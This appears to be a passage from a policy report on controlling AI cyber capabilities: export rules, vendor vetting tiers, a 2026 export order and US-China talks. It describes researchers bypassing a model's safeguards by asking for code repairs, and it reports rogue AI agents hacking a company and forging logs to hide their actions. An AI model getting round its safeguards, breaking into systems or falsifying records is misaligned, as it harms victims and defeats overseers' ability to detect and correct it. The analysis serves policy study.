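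The American position, oddly, leaves the exploit itself uncontrolled but treats an explanation of how to develop it as controlled technology, unless the explanation goes to someone who will fix the flaw or another exception applies. A human expert can send the code without the explanation, but an AI system usually supplies both in a single answer.

Criminal law avoids this problem by considering a person's intention. The bank commits no offence by keeping the exploit to test its patch, but an employee who takes the file home to break into a rival's network probably does. If the agent writes an exploit that nobody requested, or continues from the bank's machines into a supplier's, there may be no person with the unlawful intention that Article 6 requires. A treaty on AI would have to specify when a developer or user is responsible for what an agent does unasked.

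All this assumes that the bank received a copy of the agent, but many customers use AI models remotely on the developer's servers. The bureau's guidance is that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote access to software in general the same way. The regulations also don't apply to published software, which presumably includes most open-weight models. The rules that contain the negotiated exemption therefore don't cover the two main ways people obtain AI.

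The "reason to know" test suits remote access fairly well. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see customers' requests and may find out in the middle of an operation that the target never agreed to it, whereas a company that sells a copy of a program learns little about what the buyer does with it. The present test covers only what the exporter knew at the time of export, so an agreement on AI would need a duty that continues for as long as the customer has access.

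### American controls on AI models

The US government has since placed export controls on AI models twice, both times without using the intrusion-software entries or their exemptions. The first controls, in January 2025, covered the weights of unpublished models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold as more than 10^26 computing operations in training. That threshold does not depend on a model's intended use. The Trump administration has chosen not to enforce the rule.

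The second attempt came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched the models off for everyone.

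The order followed a report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Moussouris read the research paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The model had refused to review some flawed code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers then manually turned its answers into scripts for testing the patches. She argued that this was ordinary defensive work, and that no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She also compared the order with the 2013 controls, which had unintentionally restricted defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter opposing the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

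The comparison is fair in one respect. According to Mayer Brown, the order rested partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to every foreign person regardless of country or end use. It therefore treated a German maintainer repairing his own code the same as a Russian intelligence officer, while an ACE-style exemption would have distinguished between them.

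An exemption for defensive purposes might not have settled the government's worry. Officials feared that anyone could reach the model's full ability to find zero-days and write working exploits, and the reported method was to ask for a repair. If users only have to state a defensive purpose, attackers will state one too. Detecting false claims is a separate problem, which the ACE test handles only by putting the risk on the exporter.

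The dispute ended with the government accepting selected users and stronger safeguards rather than an exemption for defensive purposes. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore the stronger model, Mythos 5, to what Fortune (2026) describes as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models*, the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and promised government evaluators more access before future releases.

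The order treated remote access as an export, which departed from the department's own published opinions. A customer with staff in Canada sued, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its powers. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would expressly grant the power to control remote access. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* raises the question of what is exported when a customer calls a model from abroad, which could be the weights, the computation or the capability itself. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could eventually publish a general entry for models above certain technical thresholds. Such an entry could include the ACE test, which would be the most direct way to extend the Wassenaar exemption to AI.

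Less has changed internationally. Bromley and Brockmann advise states that support the Pall Mall Process's code of practice to review how export controls apply to software that customers use through the cloud, because governments disagree about who the exporter is and whether access without a download counts as an export. They were writing about spyware and other intrusion tools, but the answers would also determine how export controls apply to most AI models.

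### What the exemptions achieved

The exemptions seem to have done what defenders wanted. The 2015 draft drew almost 300 comments, while the 2021 rule drew 12, several of which asked mainly for guidance. Moussouris, a critic of export controls on security work, describes the exemptions as a victory. The bureau forecast that, under the new entries, about 1,010 shipments a year would use ACE and only about 50 would need a licence application. These figures are weak evidence, since officials derived them from general trade statistics before the rule took effect. One commenter called the accompanying estimate of $2,520 a year in paperwork costs far too low, but offered no other number.

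It is much harder to show that the controls restrained anyone. The best figures come from the European Union, whose member states reported between 7 and 25 licences a year for intrusion-software systems from 2015 to 2021, and 20 applications for 2022. In 2017 they issued 16 licences and refused 13, a high refusal rate that suggests licensing officers stopped some sales. SIPRI, which compiled the numbers, warns that nobody can interpret them properly without knowing which products they involved. Some applications may have been for advanced penetration-testing tools, so the controls may have stopped some defenders too. Published figures for the other years do not break down refusals by product type, and Korzak complains that nobody has gathered the data for a systematic assessment.

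The spyware trade survived. SIPRI counted 43 spyware manufacturers in 18 states in August 2025, 25 of them in India, Israel and Italy. India and Italy belong to Wassenaar, but Israel does not. It has adopted similar controls, though Korzak describes its rules on intrusion software as less strict. She adds that a company can avoid a licence requirement by moving its office. The Atlantic Council made the same point in 2026 when warning governments that want to control access to AI models country by country. Sales within the European Union do not receive the scrutiny that exports do. In 2021 the Union created a catch-all control for surveillance tools not on the list, but SIPRI found no report of any government or company using it.

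These failures have little to do with the defensive exemption. Vendors got licences or worked from places where they did not need them, rather than posing as people who report vulnerabilities, so a better definition of defence would not have stopped them.

An agreement on AI would depend more on its exemption for defensive uses than controls on spyware do. SIPRI calls spyware systems "single-use" in practice, because their makers design them only for police and intelligence agencies. Exempting defenders from a control on such products would barely weaken it, since hardly any defender needs to control a stranger's phone in secret. Penetration-testing tools were harder to handle because both defenders and attackers use them, and Wassenaar's members left them on the list and let each government decide how to treat them. Every sale of a capable AI agent for security testing raises the same difficulty.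 Resolving it in the Wassenaar text would require the consent of all 42 members, including Russia, and the result would not apply to China.

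## The case for restricting who gets access

An agreement that exempts defensive purposes needs a way to check who is claiming the exemption. Supporters of access restrictions would do this before granting access, by examining the person instead of the request. A maintainer who wants an exploit for the missing length check has an employer, a public record of work on the document reader and an obvious reason to need a proof of concept, all of which a thief would have to invent or steal.

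Restrictions on access can be temporary. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the restricted release of Mythos as a way to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models become generally available or reach malicious actors. If that is the aim, the restriction succeeds when defenders use that time well. A large company that repairs its own code may achieve a lot in a few months, while a project run by volunteers may achieve little.

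### Choosing the defenders

Researchers use the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI systems with strong cyber abilities, so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. They want developers to do more than keep attackers out. A developer that thinks only about misuse will tend to withhold a capability from everyone, which leaves defenders without it when adversaries obtain something similar elsewhere. The researchers call this gap an "offensive overhang".

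Under their procedure, a developer first measures what its model can do, including what other people could build with it. It then sets a goal, such as reducing the number of flaws in widely used open-source libraries, and ranks the defenders who could help. The ranking combines maturity, meaning how securely an organisation could use the model, with criticality, meaning how much other people depend on that organisation. The more dangerous the model, the higher a defender has to rank to get access. A developer may promote a weak model to everyone. It would manage access to a stronger one through identity checks and monitoring, and give only a few selected defenders access to the most dangerous one.

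An organisation's importance often doesn't match the maturity of its security. A small water company may be essential to the town it supplies but have no security staff. The researchers would reach such organisations through their suppliers. Under the researchers' scheme for the energy sector, security vendors and start-ups would get early access to new models, higher usage limits and permission to train the models further on security data. The checks would be light, mostly confirming who the customer is. Governments would provide test systems on which vendors could try out their products. A power company could then buy a finished product without having to manage the model itself.

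Independent security researchers would face closer checks because their access scheme gives individuals help with writing exploits. The public would use a model behind a filter that blocks requests for such help. Researchers who wanted more access would prove their identity when signing up, authenticate again whenever they used the advanced functions, and accept more detailed logging. Tens of thousands of people might qualify. Developers could hesitate to serve them for fear of being sued over a misused exploit, so governments might offer a safe harbour that protects developers from liability if they keep to an agreed range of functions and safeguards.

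For stronger models, the researchers suggest a small "rapid response force" of organisations that protect many others, such as Apple, whose devices billions of people use, or the security company CrowdStrike. Members would search their software for flaws before releasing it, so that fewer flaws would have to be patched while attackers tried to exploit them. They would submit to authentication and monitoring, and the developer might remove model abilities they do not need, such as advanced biology.

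A few models might be too dangerous to give even to these companies. The researchers propose that the operator, which could be a company or a government, keep such a model and provide only its results. The operator could warn a vendor about a flaw, or attack a bank the way a foreign intelligence service would and then tell the bank how it got in. Only a handful of people would use the model directly. But the bank would have to let the operator into its most sensitive systems. If the operator had links to an intelligence service, the bank might also fear that the service would keep some of the flaws secret for its own use.

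Some of these schemes depend on vetting much more than others. A developer hardly needs to check Apple's identity, but it may know nothing about an individual who applies from a personal email address. A scheme restricted to large organisations would exclude such individuals.

The researchers concede that a capable state can evade these controls by using open-weight models slightly behind the best ones, stealing a restricted model or building its own. They also note that customers dislike having their work recorded, so a developer can win business by monitoring less than its competitors. An agreement that set the same minimum checks for every developer would remove that advantage, which no company could remove alone.

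### How OpenAI and Anthropic vet their users

OpenAI started with individual identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated verification and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that the company aims to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a general model that refused fewer security requests. The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August 2026.

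Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to secure their systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It did not plan a general release and relied on vetting instead because, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had robust enough safeguards.

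Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that in June Anthropic invited another 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to join the group, including power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) puts the expanded group at more than 200 companies and governments, and describes two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted to join.

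Anthropic also ran a separate Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose work was interrupted by its ordinary safeguards. In October it merged the two (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Its generally available models block most cyber work, but anyone can still use them to review code and patch known flaws. The table lists the tiers at both companies, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak guidance.

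| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is meant for | Main checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Identity or business verification; a decision usually within two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Evidence of past testing work, background checks on staff, at most 75 users |
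| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank networks | Review together with the US government, at most 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents, testing patches | Identity verification; individuals also need a physical security key |
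| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Advanced authorised security testing and vulnerability research | Review of the organisation; the newest specialised model needs a further approval |

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict users to testing systems that the users own or have permission to test. OpenAI's restriction also applies to testers who have permission but exceed it. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference in every tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the filters still stop Red Team users from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. Joining a tier doesn't automatically let a security firm work for clients. Anthropic requires a second approval for each service, and OpenAI sends such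 firms to a separate partner programme.

Neither company gives a current number of participants on its programme pages. The best figures on results are for Glasswing, whose partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security. This is strong evidence that a restricted group can use a model defensively on a large scale. The figure doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners have fixed, or what the organisations outside the group missed.

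### How well the checks separate people

The tiers change what the models will do. Help Net Security describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten exercises in planning and carrying out multistage cyber operations. Under the ordinary safeguards, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

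OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a similar gap in how often its models answered requests for advanced work, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, answered 1.5 per cent of these requests under ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent for a Blue user. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was available only to Red users, answered 95.0 per cent.

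The lower tiers therefore allow little of the work that most resembles an attack, and the important boundary is between them and the tiers for penetration testers. But both companies tested their own products, and a filter that blocks a benchmark exercise may still miss a disguised request, as Fable 5's safeguards did in June.

Past that boundary, the companies rely heavily on having chosen the right customers. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that gets around a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses a Blue user, but GPT-5.6-Cyber helps a Red one. Nothing in the request shows whose Mac it is, so it could come from a penetration tester or from someone stealing accounts.

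Vetting customers consists largely of checking paperwork. Anthropic lets an established testing firm qualify with a recognised accreditation, or with recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. An in-house team must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These requirements would stop an ordinary criminal who wants quick results. An intelligence service willing to wait a year could presumably set up a company that meets the standard for small firms, or recruit an employee at a genuine one.

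Automated checks can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive them. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for individuals, withdrew Blue access from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again. An agreement that relied on companies' vetting would need to set a standard for that vetting, and probably require companies to report such mistakes to someone outside the company.

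### Giving people results instead of the model

Anthropic argued in August that the risk is greatest when a user can steer a model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a specific output, such as a patch. Its Claude Security service applies this idea. A business customer selects some of its own code, Mythos 5 scans it, and the customer receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask Mythos 5 to turn one of those flaws into an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their products on similar terms.

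OpenAI leaves more to the intermediary. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Cisco as partners. These partners can use the Blue or Red tier for a client's penetration test, but the client never gets access to the model. OpenAI has to vet a few dozen partners at most, and the partners, who know their clients' systems, deal with everyone else.

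These services resemble the proposal to keep the most dangerous models with an operator, and they reduce the need for vetting but don't eliminate it. A list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to an attacker even without an exploit. If a thief could pass off the document reader's public code as his own, the scan would show him the missing length check, and he could write the exploit with a weaker model. He would still have to do more of the work himself than a Red Team user would.

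### The version for governments

Governments have tried to make similar choices about the market for hacking tools through the Pall Mall Process. Its Code of Practice for States, which 27 countries supported in April 2025, covers how governments regulate that market and how they buy from it.

Its supporters should license each export only to "a specific end-user and for a defined lawful and legitimate purpose", without hindering legitimate cybersecurity work. They should also set national policies on what counts as legitimate use in security work, such as penetration testing, coordinated disclosure and bug bounties. They agree only to explore "Know Your Customer" requirements for companies that sell to governments.

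An end-user licence and Anthropic's Red Team tier both approve a named organisation for a stated kind of work, but they differ in who may qualify. The code accepts cybersecurity, national security, defence and the investigation of serious crime as lawful reasons to use intrusion tools. It aims to separate responsible from irresponsible use, and a government can break into a foreign network and still consider itself responsible. Each state that supports the code also decides what is legitimate under its own law. States that want to separate defence from offence would need a much narrower list of acceptable users.

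The code's preface predicts that AI will help defenders but will probably also make intrusion tools more available and harder to monitor. None of the code's practices is specific to AI. Guidelines for industry followed on 11 November 2026, and 14 of the 43 countries attending endorsed them.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic had been choosing its own users for two months when the Commerce Department's order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order led the company to disable both. Fable 5 was the public version of the underlying model and had safeguards intended to block dangerous cyber work. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available to a limited group.

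Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) says that Amazon, a Glasswing partner, reported the method for bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the method simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known time the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

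Mondaq also explains why a rule based on nationality is hard to follow. Many companies had built Anthropic's models into their own software, including internal tools and automated agents. A foreign employee could use Fable 5 through this software without logging in to Anthropic's service or even knowing which model was answering. Anthropic therefore could not have enforced the order just by checking passports at sign-up. Its customers would have had to sort their own staff by nationality and block foreign employees from ordinary office software.

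The government then approved users itself. It first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 organisations, which The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) describes as trusted American ones. It also asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", Gold reports.

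According to the AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the department then lifted the controls on condition that Anthropic look harder for security risks, work with the authorities on security protocols for its present and future models, and tell the government about malicious activity involving those models. The department reserved the right to bring the licences back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. This agreement between a state and a company on AI cyber capability was reached in less than three weeks, and it restored public access in return for better safeguards and reporting.

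But the government still helps choose who gets the least restricted access, through the joint reviews for the Specialized tier. Anthropic's existing Glasswing partners moved into that tier without a new review for the models they already used.

### Whose defenders count

In early June, Anthropic's list of defenders included organisations in more than 15 countries. By the end of the month, the government's list consisted of American organisations, though nobody had shown that the foreign power companies and hospitals had become less defensive. The government was deciding whose defence it was willing to support, which was a different question from the company's.

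In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed several grounds on which the company might turn an organisation away. One was the organisation's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access. Another was that it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, in which case Anthropic takes "a more cautious approach". Both precautions are reasonable, but the first could exclude a hospital with a spotless record because its government can give it orders. OpenAI's Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

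A Chinese official could apply the same test to the United States, and the June order would be his best evidence. A Chinese bank that relied on an American model for its security could lose access as suddenly as Anthropic's customers did, and might reasonably wonder what else the American government could compel the company to do.

Government agencies are even harder to classify, because some both defend and attack networks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helps British organisations protect themselves, but it is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also breaks into foreign networks. The US National Security Agency also does both. If a government nominates such an agency as a defender and a rival objects that it is an attacker, both descriptions are accurate. Vetting can confirm which agency is applying, but not whether it should count as a defender.

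Each state could approve its own defenders and accept the other states' lists. Wassenaar's members already leave licensing to national governments, but they mostly trust one another. Rivals would have little reason to accept each other's lists, because each could include its intelligence services, either openly or under the name of a ministry or state-owned company.

States could instead exclude every agency that conducts offensive operations, including their own. The American export exception for cybersecurity tools does this in part, but it excludes only other countries' agencies. A government would find it much harder to deny its own cyber defenders its companies' best models, and rivals could not easily verify that it had done so.

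An agreement could also define defenders by what they do, regardless of country. Hospitals, grid operators and the maintainers of widely used software are plausible candidates. Anthropic accepts some credentials from bodies that no single government runs, such as membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association. Shared criteria like these would settle many ordinary cases, but an intelligence service could still order a hospital to run the model on its behalf. Caps on the number of users, together with monitoring, might limit how much the intelligence service could do before the developer noticed.

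Providing results instead of access avoids part of the dispute. Rival states use much of the same software. If an American company finds the missing length check in the document reader and the maintainers publish a patch, a hospital in Shanghai can install it without anyone deciding whether the hospital counts as a defender. This does not work for software that only one country uses, such as the systems that run its power grid or settle payments between its banks. Somebody has to examine those systems directly, and a government is unlikely to invite in a company that works closely with its rival's government.

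## The case for restricting attacks instead of tools

Rivals that cannot agree on who counts as a defender might still agree on attacks that nobody should carry out. Under such an agreement, anyone could use any AI system to search for flaws, write exploits, test networks and produce patches. The parties could instead ban attacks on named targets, such as hospitals or the systems that control nuclear weapons, or ban AI systems from starting an attack without a human decision.

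### What the rule leaves alone

A rule against attacking hospitals would still let a maintainer, a penetration tester and an intelligence officer build the exploit for the missing length check, and officials would not have to guess their intentions from the code. Most of the security professionals' objections to restrictions on AI models would not apply to this rule, because it forbids only the attack and lets them keep their tools.

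Laws against illegal access already prohibit the intrusion itself, whether the intruder guesses passwords or uses an AI agent. But governments do not prosecute their own intelligence officers for breaking into foreign networks, so an agreement between states would mainly restrain the states themselves.

Governments may also find limits on attacks easier to accept than limits on tools. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, argued that the United States and China could agree on measures to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military innovation.

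In return, the parties give up any limit on the capabilities each can build. A state that cheats on a missile treaty has to build the missiles first, and inspectors may notice. If only attacks were restricted, a state could prepare AI agents and exploits for every power grid in the world without breaking the rule, and the first sign of a violation might be a blackout. The victim would then have to find out who caused it. Intelligence agencies could also keep their zero-days secret, leaving everyone who uses the affected software open to attack, unless a separate rule required them to report the flaws.

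Some breaches would go undetected. CNAS (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the Chinese hackers who misused Claude Code in 2025 only because they worked on its own platform, where its staff watch for abuse. The think tank expects most AI-enabled attacks to be much less visible.

Restricting attacks instead of tools gives up less warning than the comparison with missiles suggests. States cannot count each other's exploits, as Benincasa argued, so a limit on tools might also give little warning. Criminals are a bigger problem for this approach. Extorting a hospital is already a crime almost everywhere, and a promise between two governments not to attack hospitals will not stop a ransomware gang. Controls on access to AI models at least make the gang's work harder.

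States have so far given up little by promising not to attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) notes that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects, partly because attackers could not predict the results and lacked enough experts to work at scale. If AI agents supply the expertise, attacking another country's infrastructure will become more tempting, and the promise will be harder to keep.

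### Which targets

Two of the eleven voluntary UN norms of 2015 already name targets that states should not attack. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or impairs its service to the public, in breach of its obligations under international law. Each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. The reference to international law matters in wartime, because an army may then lawfully attack some installations that serve the enemy's forces.

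The second norm comes closer to separating defence from offence. Under it, states should not harm the systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with break-ins, and should not use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. It does not restrict the teams' tools. Both norms cover attacks that use AI without mentioning it, because they apply whatever tool the attacker uses.

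Compliance has been poor. In December 2015 the General Assembly called on states to follow the norms, and a year later Russian-backed hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine.

Recent proposals for the United States and China focus on fewer targets. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. It pairs an American essay by Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, with a Chinese one by Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

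Sisson proposes that only humans should be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, or on its strategically important infrastructure. According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* in The Straits Times, she fears that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Her rule does not ban attacks on these targets. A president who personally ordered an AI-enabled attack on a power grid would comply with it, though he might breach the UN norm.

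Jiang wants explicit red lines that bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official in the same dialogue, would go further on nuclear systems. Replying to an earlier essay by Sisson, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, he suggested that each country pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command. His pledge would cover AI attacks that a human had ordered, but not attacks by hackers working without AI. Programmers now use AI to write much of their code, so the two governments could disagree about whether an attack had involved it. A ban on interfering with nuclear command by any means would avoid that dispute.

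Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that takes part in the dialogue, proposes two lists in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). One would identify protected categories of critical infrastructure, and the other would be a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The negative list could forbid acts that cause no immediate damage. But Xiao presents both lists as ways to prevent misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, so the two governments would have to decide whether the lists also applied to their own agencies.

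Any list of targets needs boundaries. "Strategically important infrastructure" could cover most of a modern economy. Nuclear systems are not fully separate from conventional ones. Sun Chenghao, another member of the Tsinghua team, observes in his reply to Sisson that some satellite channels carry both nuclear and conventional military communications. Operators who used an agent to attack an enemy's conventional military communications might therefore unknowingly target and disrupt a protected system.

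### Whose decision

Requiring a human to decide whether to attack mainly addresses accidents. It does not distinguish defence from offence, because a general can order an unprovoked attack as easily as a justified one.

Accidental attacks have already happened. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reports that nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and forged logs to hide their actions. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might well have suspected the American government. A rule that only humans may start attacks would not have stopped these agents, because nobody chose to break it. The rule would also need to require developers and armed forces to contain their systems and to answer for them when containment fails.

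The rule also depends on what counts as a decision. Jiang urges the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that neither can use the term to justify more autonomy than the other expects. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang admits that this will take more research into how armed forces actually use AI. Language is also a difficulty. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the dialogue's American and Chinese experts each wrote a glossary so that they could understand what the other side meant.

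Sun's reply to Sisson describes three arrangements for human control. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval to act. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it acts without supervision. Sun warns that in many systems of the first two kinds, the person gives only formal approval and has little chance to intervene. For cyber operations, a definition of human control would have to specify what the person must know about the target and the likely effects, and whether one approval can cover a thousand break-ins.

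In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* finds that the nuclear powers still have no agreed definitions or means of holding one another to account. Sun nevertheless suggests, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), that the United States and China extend the principle to other strategic systems. Extending it to cyber operations would be harder, because leaders have always wanted to keep nuclear decisions for themselves, whereas military hackers work every day and gain a lot from automation.

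The US Army already uses AI agents to run, defend and attack networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as saying that all this work has a human in the loop for now. His command is deciding task by task what the agents may do alone, and plans to give them more autonomy as they prove reliable. The Army might therefore already comply with a rule requiring human decisions, but find it a serious constraint in a year.

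Some defenders consider human approval too slow. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that if a person has to make the decision, the whole response runs at human speed. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber forces, makes a similar point in ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*. He says that AI agents let attackers do in minutes and seconds what used to take them months, and that defences must move as fast.

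A rule restricting attacks could exempt whatever an organisation does on its own network. An agent that disconnects an infected machine or blocks a suspicious connection affects only systems whose owner has authorised it to act. The agent would need a human decision before acting on anyone else's systems. This roughly separates defence from offence according to who owns the machine, which is usually much easier to establish than what a piece of code is for.

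### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have talked about these questions but settled very little. Xiao recounts that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the last one. According to *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* (Stan, 2026), the Americans put AI-directed cyberattacks at the top of their agenda for the two leaders' September summit in Washington, while Beijing wanted to renegotiate the controls on its access to advanced chips.

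According to The Jerusalem Post, a source told Reuters that Washington had floated asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. This idea concerns cyber operations directly, but it does not distinguish defence from offence, so each laboratory would have to draw its own line, as Anthropic and OpenAI do when they vet customers. It would also work unevenly, because several leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and cannot see what other people do with the copies. Self-policing also would not restrain a government that used its own models.

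*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) explains that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the summit, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* reports that by late November the two governments were moving ahead with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel.

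Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, including cyber ones. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. That would help distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks, which is a different problem from distinguishing defence from offence. The hotline would work only if the other government answered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. She thinks they will not talk until their leaders have decided on a response, which may take days.

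Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this one of the trip's main achievements. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

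Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent's wording does not mention cyber operations. A cyberattack that blacked out a city would presumably count as a major military action, but a quiet break-in probably would not, and a civilian intelligence agency could say that its work was not military. Because the wording divides operations by size, a large defensive operation would need a human decision, while a small offensive one might not.

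Britain has proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), published on 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction. The compact might affect cyber operations indirectly, for instance by requiring states to disclose that an agent had broken into a foreign network, but none of its four subjects separates defence from offence. The compact could have wide reach because the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but the United States is likely to oppose it. The Jerusalem Post reports that Washington was urging G20 members in September to take a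 hands-off approach to AI regulation.

### Four hard cases

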